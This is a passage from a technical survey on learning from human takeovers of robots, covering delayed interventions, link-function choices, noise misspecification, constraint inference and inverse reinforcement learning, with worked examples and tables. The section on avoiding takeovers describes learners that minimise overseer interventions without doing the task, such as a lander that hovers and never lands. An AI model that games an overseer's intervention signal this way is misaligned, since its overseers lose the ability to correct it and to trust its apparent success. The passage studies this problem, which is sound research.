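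Whether to penalize the window or drop it matters most when the delay varies. In the five-run example, a learner with no window labels an average of two bad steps per run as acceptable. A four-step window catches all of those, but it also covers an average of two acceptable steps, so marking the whole window as bad still gives two wrong labels per run. Marking a two-step window as bad gives 1.2. If the learner drops the window instead, four steps is the better choice because no wrong labels remain, though some good data is lost. The robot then also has no evidence against the dropped steps, and may learn little about how it got into trouble.

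Fixed windows work less well when delays are long. Zhu and colleagues point out that a window long enough to cover the delay will include safe steps, and that steps in other runs may be as unsafe as those that prompted a takeover but never lead to one, and so count as acceptable.

They also found that learning from delayed takeovers is less effective overall, even though one might expect the extra variety to make the robot more robust. Part of the reason is that a late correction is less useful to learn from. If the expert takes the wheel just before the car hits a tree, the correction shows how to miss a tree but not how to stay on the road. Relabelling the earlier steps cannot supply the gentle correction that the expert never made.

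Bi and colleagues change the policy instead. Spencer and colleagues describe this method as learning from the human's actions, like HG-DAgger, but using a hierarchical policy based on sub-goals to allow for reaction time. One level of such a policy picks where the robot should be a little later, and another works out how to get there. The exact moment of takeover probably affects where the person steers the robot less than it affects the first movement of the controls.

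### Spreading the blame

Luo and colleagues use no window in RLIF and put the whole penalty of −1 on the last step before the takeover. In Knox and Stone's TAMER framework (2009), a person scores an agent's behavior as it acts. TAMER spreads each score over the preceding steps, in proportion to how likely the delay between each step and the score is.

The table gives the average penalty per visit to each gap in the five runs above, calculated by both methods. The first method puts each takeover's whole penalty on the final action, and the second divides it equally over the last five actions.

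| Gap | Penalty on the final action only | Penalty spread over five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 4.0 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 5.0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Spreading the penalty recovers the overseer's standard quite well. The average penalty rises until the gap reaches 3.0, the first unacceptable value, and then stays level, as it should for someone who objects equally to everything past the threshold. If the penalty falls only on the final action, a gap of 5.0 looks five times as bad as one of 3.0. But spreading also blurs the boundary, since an acceptable step at 2.5 gets 80% of the full penalty. It also depends on knowing the delays, because if the assumed distribution is too short, some bad steps would still go unpenalized.

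Reinforcement learning already passes some of the takeover penalty back to earlier actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that makes a takeover certain four steps later has a value of −0.96, so RLIF can learn to avoid it even though the action's immediate reward is 0. This works if the takeover is unavoidable once the robot errs. If the robot can correct itself before the overseer reacts, the penalty may fall on the correction.

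### Delayed stops in Lunar Lander

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* tests delayed stops with the same kind of simulated overseer it uses to test missed and spurious stops. The stop comes a fixed number of steps after the craft first does something unacceptable, or on the flight's last step if the flight ends sooner. The table gives success rates with 95% intervals.

| Delay (steps) | RLIF | RIFT |
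|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% ± 16 | 99% |
| 4 | 46% ± 21 | 99% |
| 8 | 27% ± 25 | 100% |
| 12 | 44% ± 19 | 99% |
| 16 | 39% ± 20 | 99% |
| 20 | 35% ± 27 | 99% |
| 32 | 1% ± 2 | 99% |
| 64 | 2% ± 3 | 99% |

The intervals for RLIF are so wide that the dip at 8 steps and the recovery at 12 are probably due to chance, but the collapse at 32 steps is far too large for that. The paper attributes RLIF's decline to the difficulty of telling which action caused the stop. The rule about flights that end early may have made this worse, because a craft that does something wrong shortly before landing gets its penalty at touchdown, and so learns that the overseer objects to landing.

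RIFT receives the same misplaced penalties. Many ways of flying avoid stops, but RIFT favors the one closest to its prior policy, which tries to land. RLIF has only a general preference for varied actions to guide that choice.

RIFT incurs a penalty of 1 for a stop. For departing from the prior policy, it incurs a penalty of 0.2 times the squared change in the engine commands, which range from −1 to 1. A change of 0.5 in one engine therefore adds 0.05 per step, and about 20 such steps add up to the penalty for a stop. A short correction incurs less than that, but if hovering takes a change of that size for hundreds of steps, it incurs a larger penalty than the stop it avoids. A penalty that arrives a few dozen steps late seldom outweighs the prior policy's preference for landing.

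This works only if the prior policy contains information that the takeovers don't. In a separate test, the experimenters gave RIFT a prior policy trained only to avoid stops. That policy succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed its success rate.

The delay results don't include the prior policy's own success rate, so we can't tell how much RIFT still learns from a stop that comes 64 steps late. The prior policy may account for most of the success at that delay. The delays are also short by human standards. Lunar Lander runs at 50 steps a second, so 64 steps is about 1.3 seconds, less than the two seconds that Sirius's operator took on average.

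### Waiting on purpose

Some takeovers come late because the overseer is waiting to see whether the robot recovers, rather than reacting slowly. Zhu and colleagues expect experts to wait longer as the robot improves and they trust it more.

Waiting can be a sensible decision. Suppose taking over costs the overseer an effort of c, and the robot will recover by itself with probability q. If it doesn't, the overseer has to take over later anyway, at an extra loss of x. Waiting is better if

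qc > (1 − q)x

With c = 1 and x = 0.5, the overseer should wait whenever the chance of recovery is above one third. Silence then means that the robot will probably sort itself out, which is different from approving of what it has just done. The eventual takeover shows that the overseer has given up hope, and may say more about the robot's failure to improve than about how bad its latest action was. (Teegavarapu and colleagues build their gate on this idea.)

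A blame window works better when the overseer is slow to react than when they wait on purpose. During a deliberate wait, some of the robot's steps may be reasonable attempts to recover, but the window marks them as bad along with the original mistake. A delay distribution has the same fault because it assumes the overseer had already decided to step in.

Slow reactions and deliberate waits should produce different patterns of takeovers. A slow reaction takes roughly the same time whatever the robot is carrying, and the takeover may come after the robot has begun to recover. A deliberate wait should be shorter for a glass tumbler than for a plastic one, since x is larger, and should rarely end in a takeover while the robot is recovering. The learner has little chance of telling the two apart from a log that records only the gap at each step, for one object and one speed of drift.

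Another option is to ask the expert, during the driving or after it is all over, how much error triggered each takeover, as Zhu and colleagues do. Because people are poor at giving exact numbers, the learner uses the answers only to rank stretches of the log. If the expert took over at a threshold of 8, the total error in that stretch was more than 8. If they left another stretch alone at a threshold of 5, its total was at most 5, so the first stretch was worse. If the threshold was instead 5 for the takeover and 8 for the other stretch, the learner doesn't rank them, because the total could have been 6 in the stretch with the takeover and 7 in the one without.

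The learner fits a cost function to these rankings with a logistic model of the difference in total cost. The rankings alone didn't constrain the costs enough, so Zhu and colleagues added a second source of training data. They add random noise to the expert's actions and train the cost function to output the size of the noise. The robot then learns to copy the expert where the expert was in control and to keep the predicted cost low everywhere. In simulated driving and humanoid tasks, this approach outperformed methods that ignore delay.

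When a takeover comes late, the expert's threshold is recorded as higher, whether they were patient or distracted. This does little harm when the learner ranks stretches that ended in a takeover, because the error did build up to at least the reported level. Rankings of stretches without a takeover are less reliable. The expert reports a precise threshold only after stepping in, so if they were looking away and never noticed the mistake, the log has only the threshold they were supposed to be using, and the learner ranks a bad stretch as a good one.

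## How does the choice of model change the value or constraint that is learned?

Suppose a household robot makes three kinds of mistake: it nudges cups, spills drinks and cracks plates. In a very long log, the overseer took over at 84.1% of the steps where the robot was about to nudge a cup, 97.7% of those where it was about to spill a drink, and 99.87% of those where it was about to crack a plate.

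With a sharp-threshold rule and some allowance for errors, the learner infers that all three mistakes are past the threshold, so it learns a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable actions. With a smooth model, it learns a graded scale, so it also infers that cracking a plate is the worst of the three and can estimate how much worse.

Spencer and colleagues argue that a robot can learn to act optimally everywhere only by querying the expert everywhere. A robot that only has to be good enough can often learn just a level set of the value function, which is the boundary where the value crosses one particular level. It needs to learn more when it can't avoid every unacceptable action, such as when a shelf is already tipping over and it must choose whether to save the plates or the cups.

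### Magnitudes depend on the assumed curve

The learner converts a takeover rate into a distance past the threshold by inverting the link function. The distance is σΦ⁻¹(rate) under a probit model and ln(rate/(1 − rate))/β under a logistic model.

| Mistake | Takeover rate | Distance under the probit model (in units of σ) | Distance under the logistic model (in units of 1/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudged cup | 84.1% | 1.00 | 1.67 |
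| Spilled drink | 97.7% | 2.00 | 3.76 |
| Cracked plate | 99.87% | 3.00 | 6.61 |

The distances are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 under the probit model, but about 1 : 2.25 : 3.96 under the logistic model. This difference can change what the robot does. Suppose the threshold is so low that each distance is practically the whole gap, and the robot must either crack two plates or nudge seven cups. Under the probit model, cracking two plates is as bad as nudging six cups, so the robot cracks the plates. Under the logistic model, it is as bad as nudging about 7.9 cups, so the robot nudges the cups.

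A longer log would not distinguish the two models, because both fit all three rates exactly. A curve that put the mistakes at distances of 1, 10 and 11 would also fit the rates exactly. If the only assumption is that the curve rises, the learner can recover the order of the three mistakes but not their spacing.

Lapses in attention make the top of the scale even less certain. If the overseer misses one in 740 bad steps through inattention alone, that accounts for every missed takeover with plates, and the gap for a cracked plate could be arbitrarily large.

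The learner can measure the curve instead of assuming it if the relative sizes of some gaps are already known. A path on which the robot drops the tumbler with probability p has a gap of (p − 0.02)L, so paths with drop chances of 22%, 32% and 42% have evenly spaced gaps, whatever L is. If those paths had produced the three takeover rates above, the learner could reject the logistic model, because only the probit distances are evenly spaced. It could then use the measured curve for cups and plates, if the overseer is equally noisy about them.

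### Why noise reveals magnitude at all

A noisier overseer can give more information about how bad an action is. With c = 2.5, an overseer who follows a sharp rule takes over every time at gaps of 3 and 5, so the two gaps look the same in the log. An overseer with a logistic curve, the same c, and β = 1 takes over 62% of the time at a gap of 3 and 92% of the time at a gap of 5, a difference that would be obvious after a hundred steps at each gap.

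Electronics engineers use the same effect, called dithering. A detector that reports only whether a voltage exceeds some limit gives the same reading for every voltage above that limit. If an engineer adds random noise with a known distribution, the share of positive readings rises with the voltage, so the engineer can work out the voltage from that share.

The learner can estimate the gap precisely only if the noise is moderate. Suppose the learner knows c and β, and estimates a gap of 5 from 100 steps. With β = 1, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.38. With β = 0.1, the overseer takes over only 56% of the time and the standard error rises to about 2. With β = 4, the overseer misses one takeover in 22,000, so the overseer would almost certainly take over at all 100 steps, and the learner could conclude only that the gap is probably above 3.4.

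Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove an extreme version of this for learning rewards from choices in general. A person chooses between an option worth nothing and an option worth θ, a whole number from 1 to some maximum. A perfectly rational person always takes the second option, so an observer learns nothing about θ from their choices. A person who follows the Boltzmann model takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ, so anyone who knows this probability can work out θ exactly.

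Knowing the exact probability is a strong requirement. With β = 1, the person picks the worthless option 0.012% of the time if θ is 9 and 0.005% of the time if θ is 10. A learner would need tens of thousands of choices to tell the two values of θ apart.

Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of irrational behavior on 20 small random decision problems. After 30 observed steps, seven of the eight, including Boltzmann noise, had a setting that let the learner infer the reward better than it could from perfectly rational behavior. Irrational behavior can help the learner even when it isn't random. In a simulated driving task with four possible weights on speed, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way at every weight. One who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when the weight was high, which revealed about half of the information needed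 to identify the weight.

These gains require the right model of the person. When a simulated person had a systematic bias and the learner assumed Boltzmann noise, the learner sometimes did worse than if it had learned nothing from the person's behavior.

### Two policies that the models rank differently

RLIF and similar methods train the robot to cause as few takeovers as possible, so the overseer's link function affects which policy looks best. Suppose c = 2.5 and β = 1. Policy A has a gap of 2 at every step. Policy B acts exactly as the overseer would at 90% of steps and has a gap of 5 at the other 10%.

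A and B should be compared by their average gap. If Q is calculated assuming that the overseer's policy is followed from the next step on, the robot's total expected loss relative to the overseer is its average gap divided by 1 − γ. The average is taken over the states the robot itself visits, with later states given less weight. With γ = 0.99, A loses 200 and B loses 50.

| Policy | Average gap | Takeovers under the sharp rule | Takeovers under the logistic model |
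|---|---|---|---|
| A: gap of 2 at every step | 2 | 0% | 38% |
| B: gap of 5 at 10% of steps | 0.5 | 10% | 16% |
| B with a gap of 50 instead of 5 | 5 | 10% | 17% |

If the overseer follows the sharp rule, a robot that minimizes takeovers chooses A, because A never crosses the threshold. If the overseer follows the logistic model, the robot chooses B, which is the better policy.

If B's bad gap is 50 instead of 5, its average gap rises to 5 and its total loss to 500, so A becomes the better policy. The sharp rule now leads to the right choice, and the logistic model to the wrong one. The logistic curve has already flattened out by a gap of 5, so making the bad action ten times worse raises the chance of a takeover only from 92% to almost 100%. B becomes worse than A once its bad gap exceeds 20, but a robot using the logistic model would still choose B.

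Neither model is right in general. Under the sharp-threshold model, losses below the threshold don't count, however often they occur. Under either model, a disaster counts about the same as any other action well past the threshold.

A threshold rule with fixed error rates ranks the policies in the same order as the sharp rule. With a hit rate of 0.95, policy A causes takeovers at 5% of steps and both versions of policy B at 14%. The bound that Luo and colleagues prove for RLIF includes a term for the losses that such an overseer tolerates. It is the threshold times the share of states in which the robot's action differs from the overseer's, divided by 1 − γ. For policy A, whose action differs in every state, the term is 250, not far above the policy's actual loss of 200.

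A very noisy overseer would lead to the right choice in both cases. With β = 0.02, the curve is almost a straight line from a gap of 0 to a gap of 50, so the takeover rate depends mainly on the average gap. That rate is 49.8% for A, 49.0% for the first version of B and 51.1% for the second. But a robot would need tens of thousands of steps to detect the difference between A and the first version of B, and an overseer who takes over about half the time regardless of what the robot does provides little protection.

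The learner could use the logistic curve to estimate each gap, then average the gaps rather than the takeovers. This would work for a bad gap of 5, but at a gap of 50 the overseer would miss only about one takeover in 4 × 10²⁰, so no realistic log would contain a miss. A thousand takeovers in a row would show that the gap is probably above 8.3, but not whether it is above 20.

### The geometry of avoiding takeovers

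Even with a perfectly reliable overseer, a robot can avoid takeovers without doing its job. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* explains why. It describes each policy by its occupancy measure, the share of time the policy spends on each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. If the robot can randomize its actions freely, the occupancy measures of all possible policies form a polytope, a shape with corners and flat sides, usually in many more than three dimensions.

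A policy's takeover rate is the average chance of a takeover across all combinations of state and action, weighted by the share of time the policy spends on each. The policies with the lowest rate therefore always form a face of the polytope, and that face can be a single corner, an edge or a whole side.

If every flight of a lander is a landing, a hover or a crash, its possible policies form a triangle with one corner for each outcome. When the overseer stops only crashes, every point on the edge between landing and hovering has the lowest possible takeover rate. When the overseer also stops hovering, only the landing corner has the lowest rate.

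The paper measures how informative an overseer is by the largest difference in true reward between any two policies on this face. If the difference is tiny, the robot can pick any policy on the face. If the face contains more than one policy, then whichever one a fixed rule picks, another would be better under some possible reward.

In one Lunar Lander experiment, the simulated overseer stopped the craft only if it was descending too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid the stops by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. RIFT, which also keeps close to a prior policy, learned to land. When the overseer reacted only to horizontal motion, RIFT sometimes crashed because no stop had penalized a hard landing. In a simulation of a running robot, RLIF bounced up and down and made slow progress, while RIFT ran faster.

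The paper also proves which policy each method picks from the face as its regularization becomes very weak. In that limit, the robot solves a smaller reinforcement learning problem that contains only the actions on the face. This excludes both the actions that the overseer would stop and earlier actions that make a stop unavoidable. For example, if the lander fires its engine downward and will fall too fast to brake, the overseer might not object until later, but the action is already off the face.

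Within the smaller problem, RLIF has only its bonus for varied actions, while RIFT rewards each action with the logarithm of its probability under the prior policy. Regularizing toward the prior also guarantees that the takeover rate will not rise above the prior's, whereas a bonus for varied actions can increase takeovers if it is too large.

### When every policy causes takeovers

The result about the smaller problem assumes that at least one policy never causes a takeover. The lowest possible rate is then zero, so a policy on the face cannot use any action that has even a small chance of causing a takeover. The proof can treat those actions, and any that unavoidably lead to them, as forbidden. A robot that keeps to the remaining actions never causes a takeover.

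A smooth link function gives every action some chance of a takeover, so no policy can reduce that chance to zero. With c = 2.5 and β = 1, the overseer would take over at 7.6% of steps even if the robot did exactly what the overseer would have done.

The policies with the lowest takeover rate still form a face, because the takeover rate is still a weighted sum. But the face no longer represents everything the overseer accepts. Two actions can share it only if they lead to exactly the same long-run takeover rate, so it usually shrinks to a single corner. Suppose landing has a gap of 0 and hovering a gap of 2. With a sharp rule and c = 2.5, both are on the face. With a logistic curve, the same c and β = 1, hovering leads to takeovers 38% of the time and landing 7.6% of the time, so only landing stays on the face.

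A smooth overseer is therefore more informative here than a sharp one, but the single corner can still be the wrong policy, as it was for the second version of policy B.

Fixed error rates also give every action some chance of a takeover. But as long as the overseer hands back control afterwards, they don't change the order of the policies, so the face stays the same. The paper's tests with missed and spurious stops used constant error rates, so they don't show how RIFT would handle an overseer whose chance of stopping the craft rises gradually with the gap.

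In another test, the experimenters made the simulated overseer so strict that it objected to some of the expert's descent speeds. RIFT still learned to land. It descended more slowly than either the expert or its prior policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt when the first failed.

### Constraints as forbidden sets

The choice between a sharp boundary and a graded scale also arises when a system learns constraints from demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner knows the reward but not the constraints, and looks for a set of forbidden states, actions or features that would explain why the demonstrator doesn't collect more reward. The probability of a permitted path is proportional to exp(β × its total reward), as in the Boltzmann model, and the probability of a forbidden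 path is zero.

Suppose this model predicts that, without any constraints, a person carrying drinks will cross the rug on 60% of trips, follow the wall on 30% and go through the kitchen on 10%. In ten demonstrations, the person never crosses the rug. Forbidding the rug makes each of the other two routes 2.5 times as likely, because they now share all of the probability instead of 40% of it. The ten demonstrations together become 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500, times as likely. In general, the method looks for the constraint that rules out as much of the predicted probability as possible without ruling out any path the person took.

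If the person crosses the rug even once, the likelihood of that constraint drops to zero. A sharp-threshold rule fails in the same way when a log contains a single missed takeover. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if no demonstration violates it, and suggest relaxing this requirement in future work.

The method also needs a limit on which constraints it considers. Otherwise, the most likely explanation is always that everything the person didn't do is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry add one simple constraint at a time and stop when the next one would barely improve the fit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version that penalizes larger constraint sets. The method can also consider only a list of plausible constraints, such as the candidate unsafe regions that *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for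 Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* computes from different beliefs about how a robot moves.

Scobee and Sastry tested their method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The method marked enough of the obstacle's squares as forbidden to make the whole area unlikely to be visited, but it also marked three squares outside the obstacle. In a simulated grid, it missed one of the forbidden actions, a diagonal move away from the goal, because nobody would have wanted to make that move anyway. A constraint can be learned from demonstrations only if the person would otherwise have been tempted to break it, and from takeovers only if the robot tries to break it.

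### Constraints as penalties and averages

A graded alternative is to penalize crossing the rug instead of forbidding it. If the person crosses it on one trip in ten, a Boltzmann model with β = 1 fits best with a penalty of about 2.6. As with takeover rates, that figure depends on the assumed curve. If the person never crosses the rug, the best-fitting penalty is infinite, which amounts to a hard constraint. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) uses penalties of this kind and aims to minimize their sum.

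Penalties let one violation be weighed against another, but a large enough reward will justify any violation. Scobee and Sastry consider hard constraints more natural for requirements such as not hitting pedestrians.

Hard constraints can rule out every option when outcomes are partly random. "Never drop the tumbler" would forbid every path across the table, because the robot has a 2% chance of dropping it even on the middle path. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) addresses this by estimating both the constraints and how much risk the person tolerates.

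Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, instead learn constraints that hold on average over many runs. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. Find the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its average cost within a fixed limit.
2. Change the cost function so that the policies found so far cost as much as possible, while the expert's average cost stays within the limit.

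Under idealized assumptions, the process ends with a policy that behaves just like the expert. Gaurav and colleagues can fix the limit in advance because multiplying the costs and the limit by the same number gives an equivalent constraint. For the same reason, the tumbler log could determine only L/c when the threshold was unknown. The practical version of the method uses a simpler second step and is no longer guaranteed to match the expert, though it still converged in their experiments.

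An average constraint lets good runs make up for bad ones. If the robot may drop at most 5% of tumblers on average, it can take the edge path on about one trip in ten and the middle path on the rest. An overseer who objects to the edge path would take over whenever the robot took it, so an average constraint would describe that overseer badly. But an average constraint handles the two policies from earlier correctly. If the learner knew the gaps, a limit of 1 on the average gap would accept the first version of B and reject A and the second version of B.

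Some methods track uncertainty about the constraints. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) finds all the constraints that fit the demonstrations, assigns them probabilities, and updates those probabilities as the robot runs into constraints while working. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) infers constraints of different severity from groups of demonstrations that a person has ranked. The ranking directly shows which violations are worse, so the learner doesn't need to see the person behave inconsistently to infer this.

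An engineer can also turn a smooth takeover model into a hard constraint by setting a limit on the chance of a takeover. With c = 2.5 and β = 1, a limit of 10% per step allows gaps of up to 0.3, while a limit of 5% would forbid even the overseer's own actions.

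## What happens when the assumed noise level is wrong?

A learner that fits a logistic model to a log of takeovers needs a value for β, which it cannot infer from the log alone. Suppose Ann puts the loss from a dropped tumbler at 10, with a threshold c of 1 and a β of 1. Ben puts the loss at 20, with a c of 2 and a β of 0.5. On the edge path, β(Δ − c) is 1 × (2.8 − 1) for Ann and 0.5 × (5.6 − 2) for Ben. Both equal 1.8, so Ann and Ben each take over 86% of the time. Their takeover probabilities also match on every other path, because doubling all values, including c, and halving β leaves β(Δ − c) unchanged.

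We can still estimate the product βc from the log. When the robot does exactly what the overseer would have done, the gap is 0, so a takeover rate of p implies βc = ln((1 − p)/p). A rate of 27% gives βc = 1, which fits both Ann and Ben.

Other models of stopping have the same ambiguity. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), the chance that a person switches a robot off depends only on β times a difference in reward. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses no threshold and sets the chance of a stop at each step to 1 − exp(−λS), where S is the sum of the value gaps so far, with older gaps counting for less. A larger λ describes a less forgiving overseer, but doubling every gap and halving λ leaves the chance of a stop the same. The learner starts from a standard normal prior over rewards, which in effect chooses a scale.

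The scale often doesn't matter. A robot that only has to pick its best action picks the same one if all the values double. But β does matter when something else has already fixed the scale. Suppose the learner knows that c = 1, the true β is 1, and the learner assumes 2. From a long log, it will estimate each gap as

c + (1/2)(Δ − c)

so a gap of 2.8 becomes 1.9 and a gap of 0.56 becomes 0.78. If the robot must make either one mistake with a gap of 2.8 or four with a gap of 0.56, the four small ones are better (2.24 in total). The learner's estimates favor the single large one, because 1.9 is less than 3.12.

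### Overconfidence and underconfidence

When the log is short, a wrong β also makes the learner more or less confident than it should be. Suppose again that c = 1 and the true β is 1, and that the tumbler is equally likely to be glass or plastic. The robot takes the edge path four times, and the overseer takes over on the first three trips but does nothing on the fourth.

| Assumed noise | Odds after three takeovers | Odds after the fourth trip |
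|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 (too much noise) | 1.4 to 1 for glass | 1.2 to 1 for glass |
| β = 1 (correct) | 10.5 to 1 for glass | 2.5 to 1 for glass |
| β = 10 (too little noise) | 560,000 to 1 for glass | 116 to 1 for plastic |
| Sharp rule | certainly glass | neither is possible |

The learner that assumes β = 10 assigns glass a probability close to 1 after three trips, then assigns plastic a fairly high probability after four. The early estimate is unjustified because this overseer would take over three times in a row 6% of the time even if the tumbler were plastic. About 9% of the logs that begin with three takeovers therefore involve a plastic tumbler, but the learner puts that probability below two in a million, and the sharp rule is the limiting case of the same error.

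Assuming too much noise slows learning. If the tumbler is glass, a learner with the correct β needs about 6 trips on average to reach odds of 19 to 1. One that assumes β = 0.1 needs about 39.

A learner that assumes too much noise can also give too little weight to real objections. Suppose nearly all the tumblers in the house are plastic, so the robot starts with odds of 19 to 1 for plastic, and the overseer takes over five times in a row. With β = 1, the odds become 2.7 to 1 for glass. With β = 0.1, they are still 11 to 1 for plastic, and the robot has little reason to leave the edge path.

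### Fitted and default noise levels

Ghosal and colleagues measured how much a wrong β impairs reward learning from demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, and emergency stops. A simulated person gave five pieces of feedback about a 10-by-10 grid with squares in four colors, and the learner had to infer the reward for each color. In the default condition, the learner assumed β = 1. In the fitted condition, it first estimated β from a calibration phase, in which the person gave five pieces of feedback for each of four known reward functions. An "oracle" learner knew the true β.

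For all three kinds of feedback, including stops, the fitted learner did much better than the default one and about as well as the oracle when the feedback was very noisy. When the default β was too low instead of too high, the robot's learned policies were hardly any worse, but its reward estimates were less accurate.

Ghosal and colleagues explain this asymmetry with a short proof. If the person always chooses the best option, the true reward is among the best-fitting rewards whatever β is assumed. If the person makes a mistake, the upper limit on the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. They therefore advise erring toward a low β. That advice depends on the robot starting without strong expectations. In the house full of plastic tumblers, a low β would leave the robot carrying glass along the edge for longer.

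Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases. Regret is the share of the achievable improvement over random behavior that the robot misses. With demonstrations from a simulated person who was both shortsighted and too focused on extreme rewards, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. Fitting β did not help when the person was too optimistic about the outcomes of actions. When a shortsighted person made emergency stops, the improvement was slight and not significant.

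Seven people then gave demonstrations and comparisons in the same kind of grid. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery, and fitting β improved what the robot learned from the demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, where people made few mistakes. Nobody in this study stopped a robot, so the evidence on stops comes only from simulation. The simulated overseers knew the robot's plan in advance, which makes it easier to stop the robot at the right moment.

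### Errors that a Boltzmann model tolerates

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behavior. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which errors in the assumed model of the person still let the learner infer a reward function that ranks all policies correctly. They prove that, for a Boltzmann model, the only such error is a wrong value of the noise parameter β. If the model assumes a perfectly optimal person, the counterpart of the sharp rule, any error can produce a wrong ranking.

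Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong β only multiplies the learned reward by a positive constant, given unlimited data and a reward whose scale is free to vary. This seems to contradict Ghosal and colleagues, who found that overestimating β could do serious damage, but the settings differ. Ghosal and colleagues gave the learner five pieces of feedback and considered only reward functions of a fixed overall size, so the learner could not compensate for the error by rescaling the reward. A learner that already knows c in units of value is in a similar position.

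If the learner only has to find the best policy, rather than rank all of them, the person's behavior can differ much more from the Boltzmann model. The person can choose actions with any probabilities, as long as every action has a nonzero probability and the best actions have the highest.

Other errors can be far more damaging than a wrong β. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank policies the same way. They prove that if the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how actions change the world, the distance can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, which they consider very large. Arbitrarily small differences between the person's action probabilities and the model's can also cause large errors,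 though the longer paper notes that the proof relies on reward functions very close to zero, which are unlikely in practice.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) is more optimistic. It also proves that, in the worst case, a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts and the inferred reward can still be badly wrong. In the construction, the person deviates from the model at precisely the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident. The paper then shows that if both the person's behavior and the model respond smoothly enough to changes in the reward, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the average divergence between the behavior and the model.

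In simulated tests in grid mazes and Lunar Lander, small errors in the assumed model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. The simulated people misunderstood how their actions worked, were shortsighted or were still learning. A test with human data used flights from ten people, who tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, and a single policy trained to imitate the whole group. As the assumed model moved from near-optimal flying toward this policy, the learner's estimate of the landing pad's location became steadily more accurate.

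In these experiments, the learner had to infer a single number, such as the position of the pad. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function, which leaves far more wrong answers that fit the data, and they acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results. A robot that knows everything except whether a tumbler is glass is closer to Hong and colleagues' setting than to Skalse and Abate's.

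Hong and colleagues used only demonstrations and did not vary the noise level, and Skalse and Abate analyzed a person's own choice of actions, so neither group studied takeovers. Chan and colleagues also used observed behavior rather than takeovers. In their tests, wrongly assuming Boltzmann noise (with β = 10) could mislead the learner and did much more harm than the irrationality itself.

### Noise that changes

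Skalse and Abate's theorem allows only one error, a wrong β that stays the same in every state. But an overseer's β may vary during a session. A learner that assumes a constant β̂ will then estimate each distance from the threshold as β/β̂ times the true distance.

Suppose fatigue lowers an overseer's β from 2 in the morning to 0.5 in the afternoon. The robot nudges cups in the morning and cracks plates in the afternoon, and both mistakes are 1 unit past the threshold. The overseer takes over in 88% of the cup cases and 62% of the plate cases. A learner that assumes β = 1 would infer that nudging cups is 2 units past the threshold and cracking plates is 0.5 units past it, a fourfold difference that comes entirely from fatigue. If the robot had made both mistakes at both times of day, the learner could have compared their takeover rates within each session and found that they were equally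 bad.

Noise may also shrink when the stakes are obvious. An overseer might watch a glass tumbler closely, with a β of 3, and a plastic one casually, with a β of 1. For a mistake 1 unit past the threshold, the overseer would take over 95% of the time with glass and 73% of the time with plastic. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both would attribute the higher rate with glass to a larger loss and place that mistake 3 units past the threshold. It would also triple the distance below the threshold for acceptable actions with glass, and so overstate how safe they were.

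Some methods let β vary with the context. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* assigns a β to each comparison that a person makes between two answers from a language model. A second language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, and the method sets

β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how quickly it falls. In tests where biased choices outnumbered correct ones by three to one, models trained this way were less likely to prefer biased answers. The method uses the choice itself as well as the situation, so a sound answer to a misleading question keeps a high β. For takeovers, an engineer could base a similar estimate on how long the overseer has been working or where they are looking.

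*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own β, because a person demonstrating the task may overlook some features. When the robot asks for new demonstrations that focus on one feature, the method changes the β values but keeps the same reward. The fitting formula multiplies each feature's β by its reward weight, so the trade-off between β and value arises separately for every feature. The method tunes its high and low β values on simulated feedback.

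### A strict and a lenient overseer in one log

Suppose a strict overseer has a sharp threshold of 1.5 and a lenient one has a sharp threshold of 3.5. Each watches the same number of steps at gaps of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the log doesn't record who was on duty. The best-fitting logistic curve has a threshold of 2.5 and a β of about 1.9.

| Gap | Strict overseer | Lenient overseer | Both together | Fitted logistic curve |
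|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
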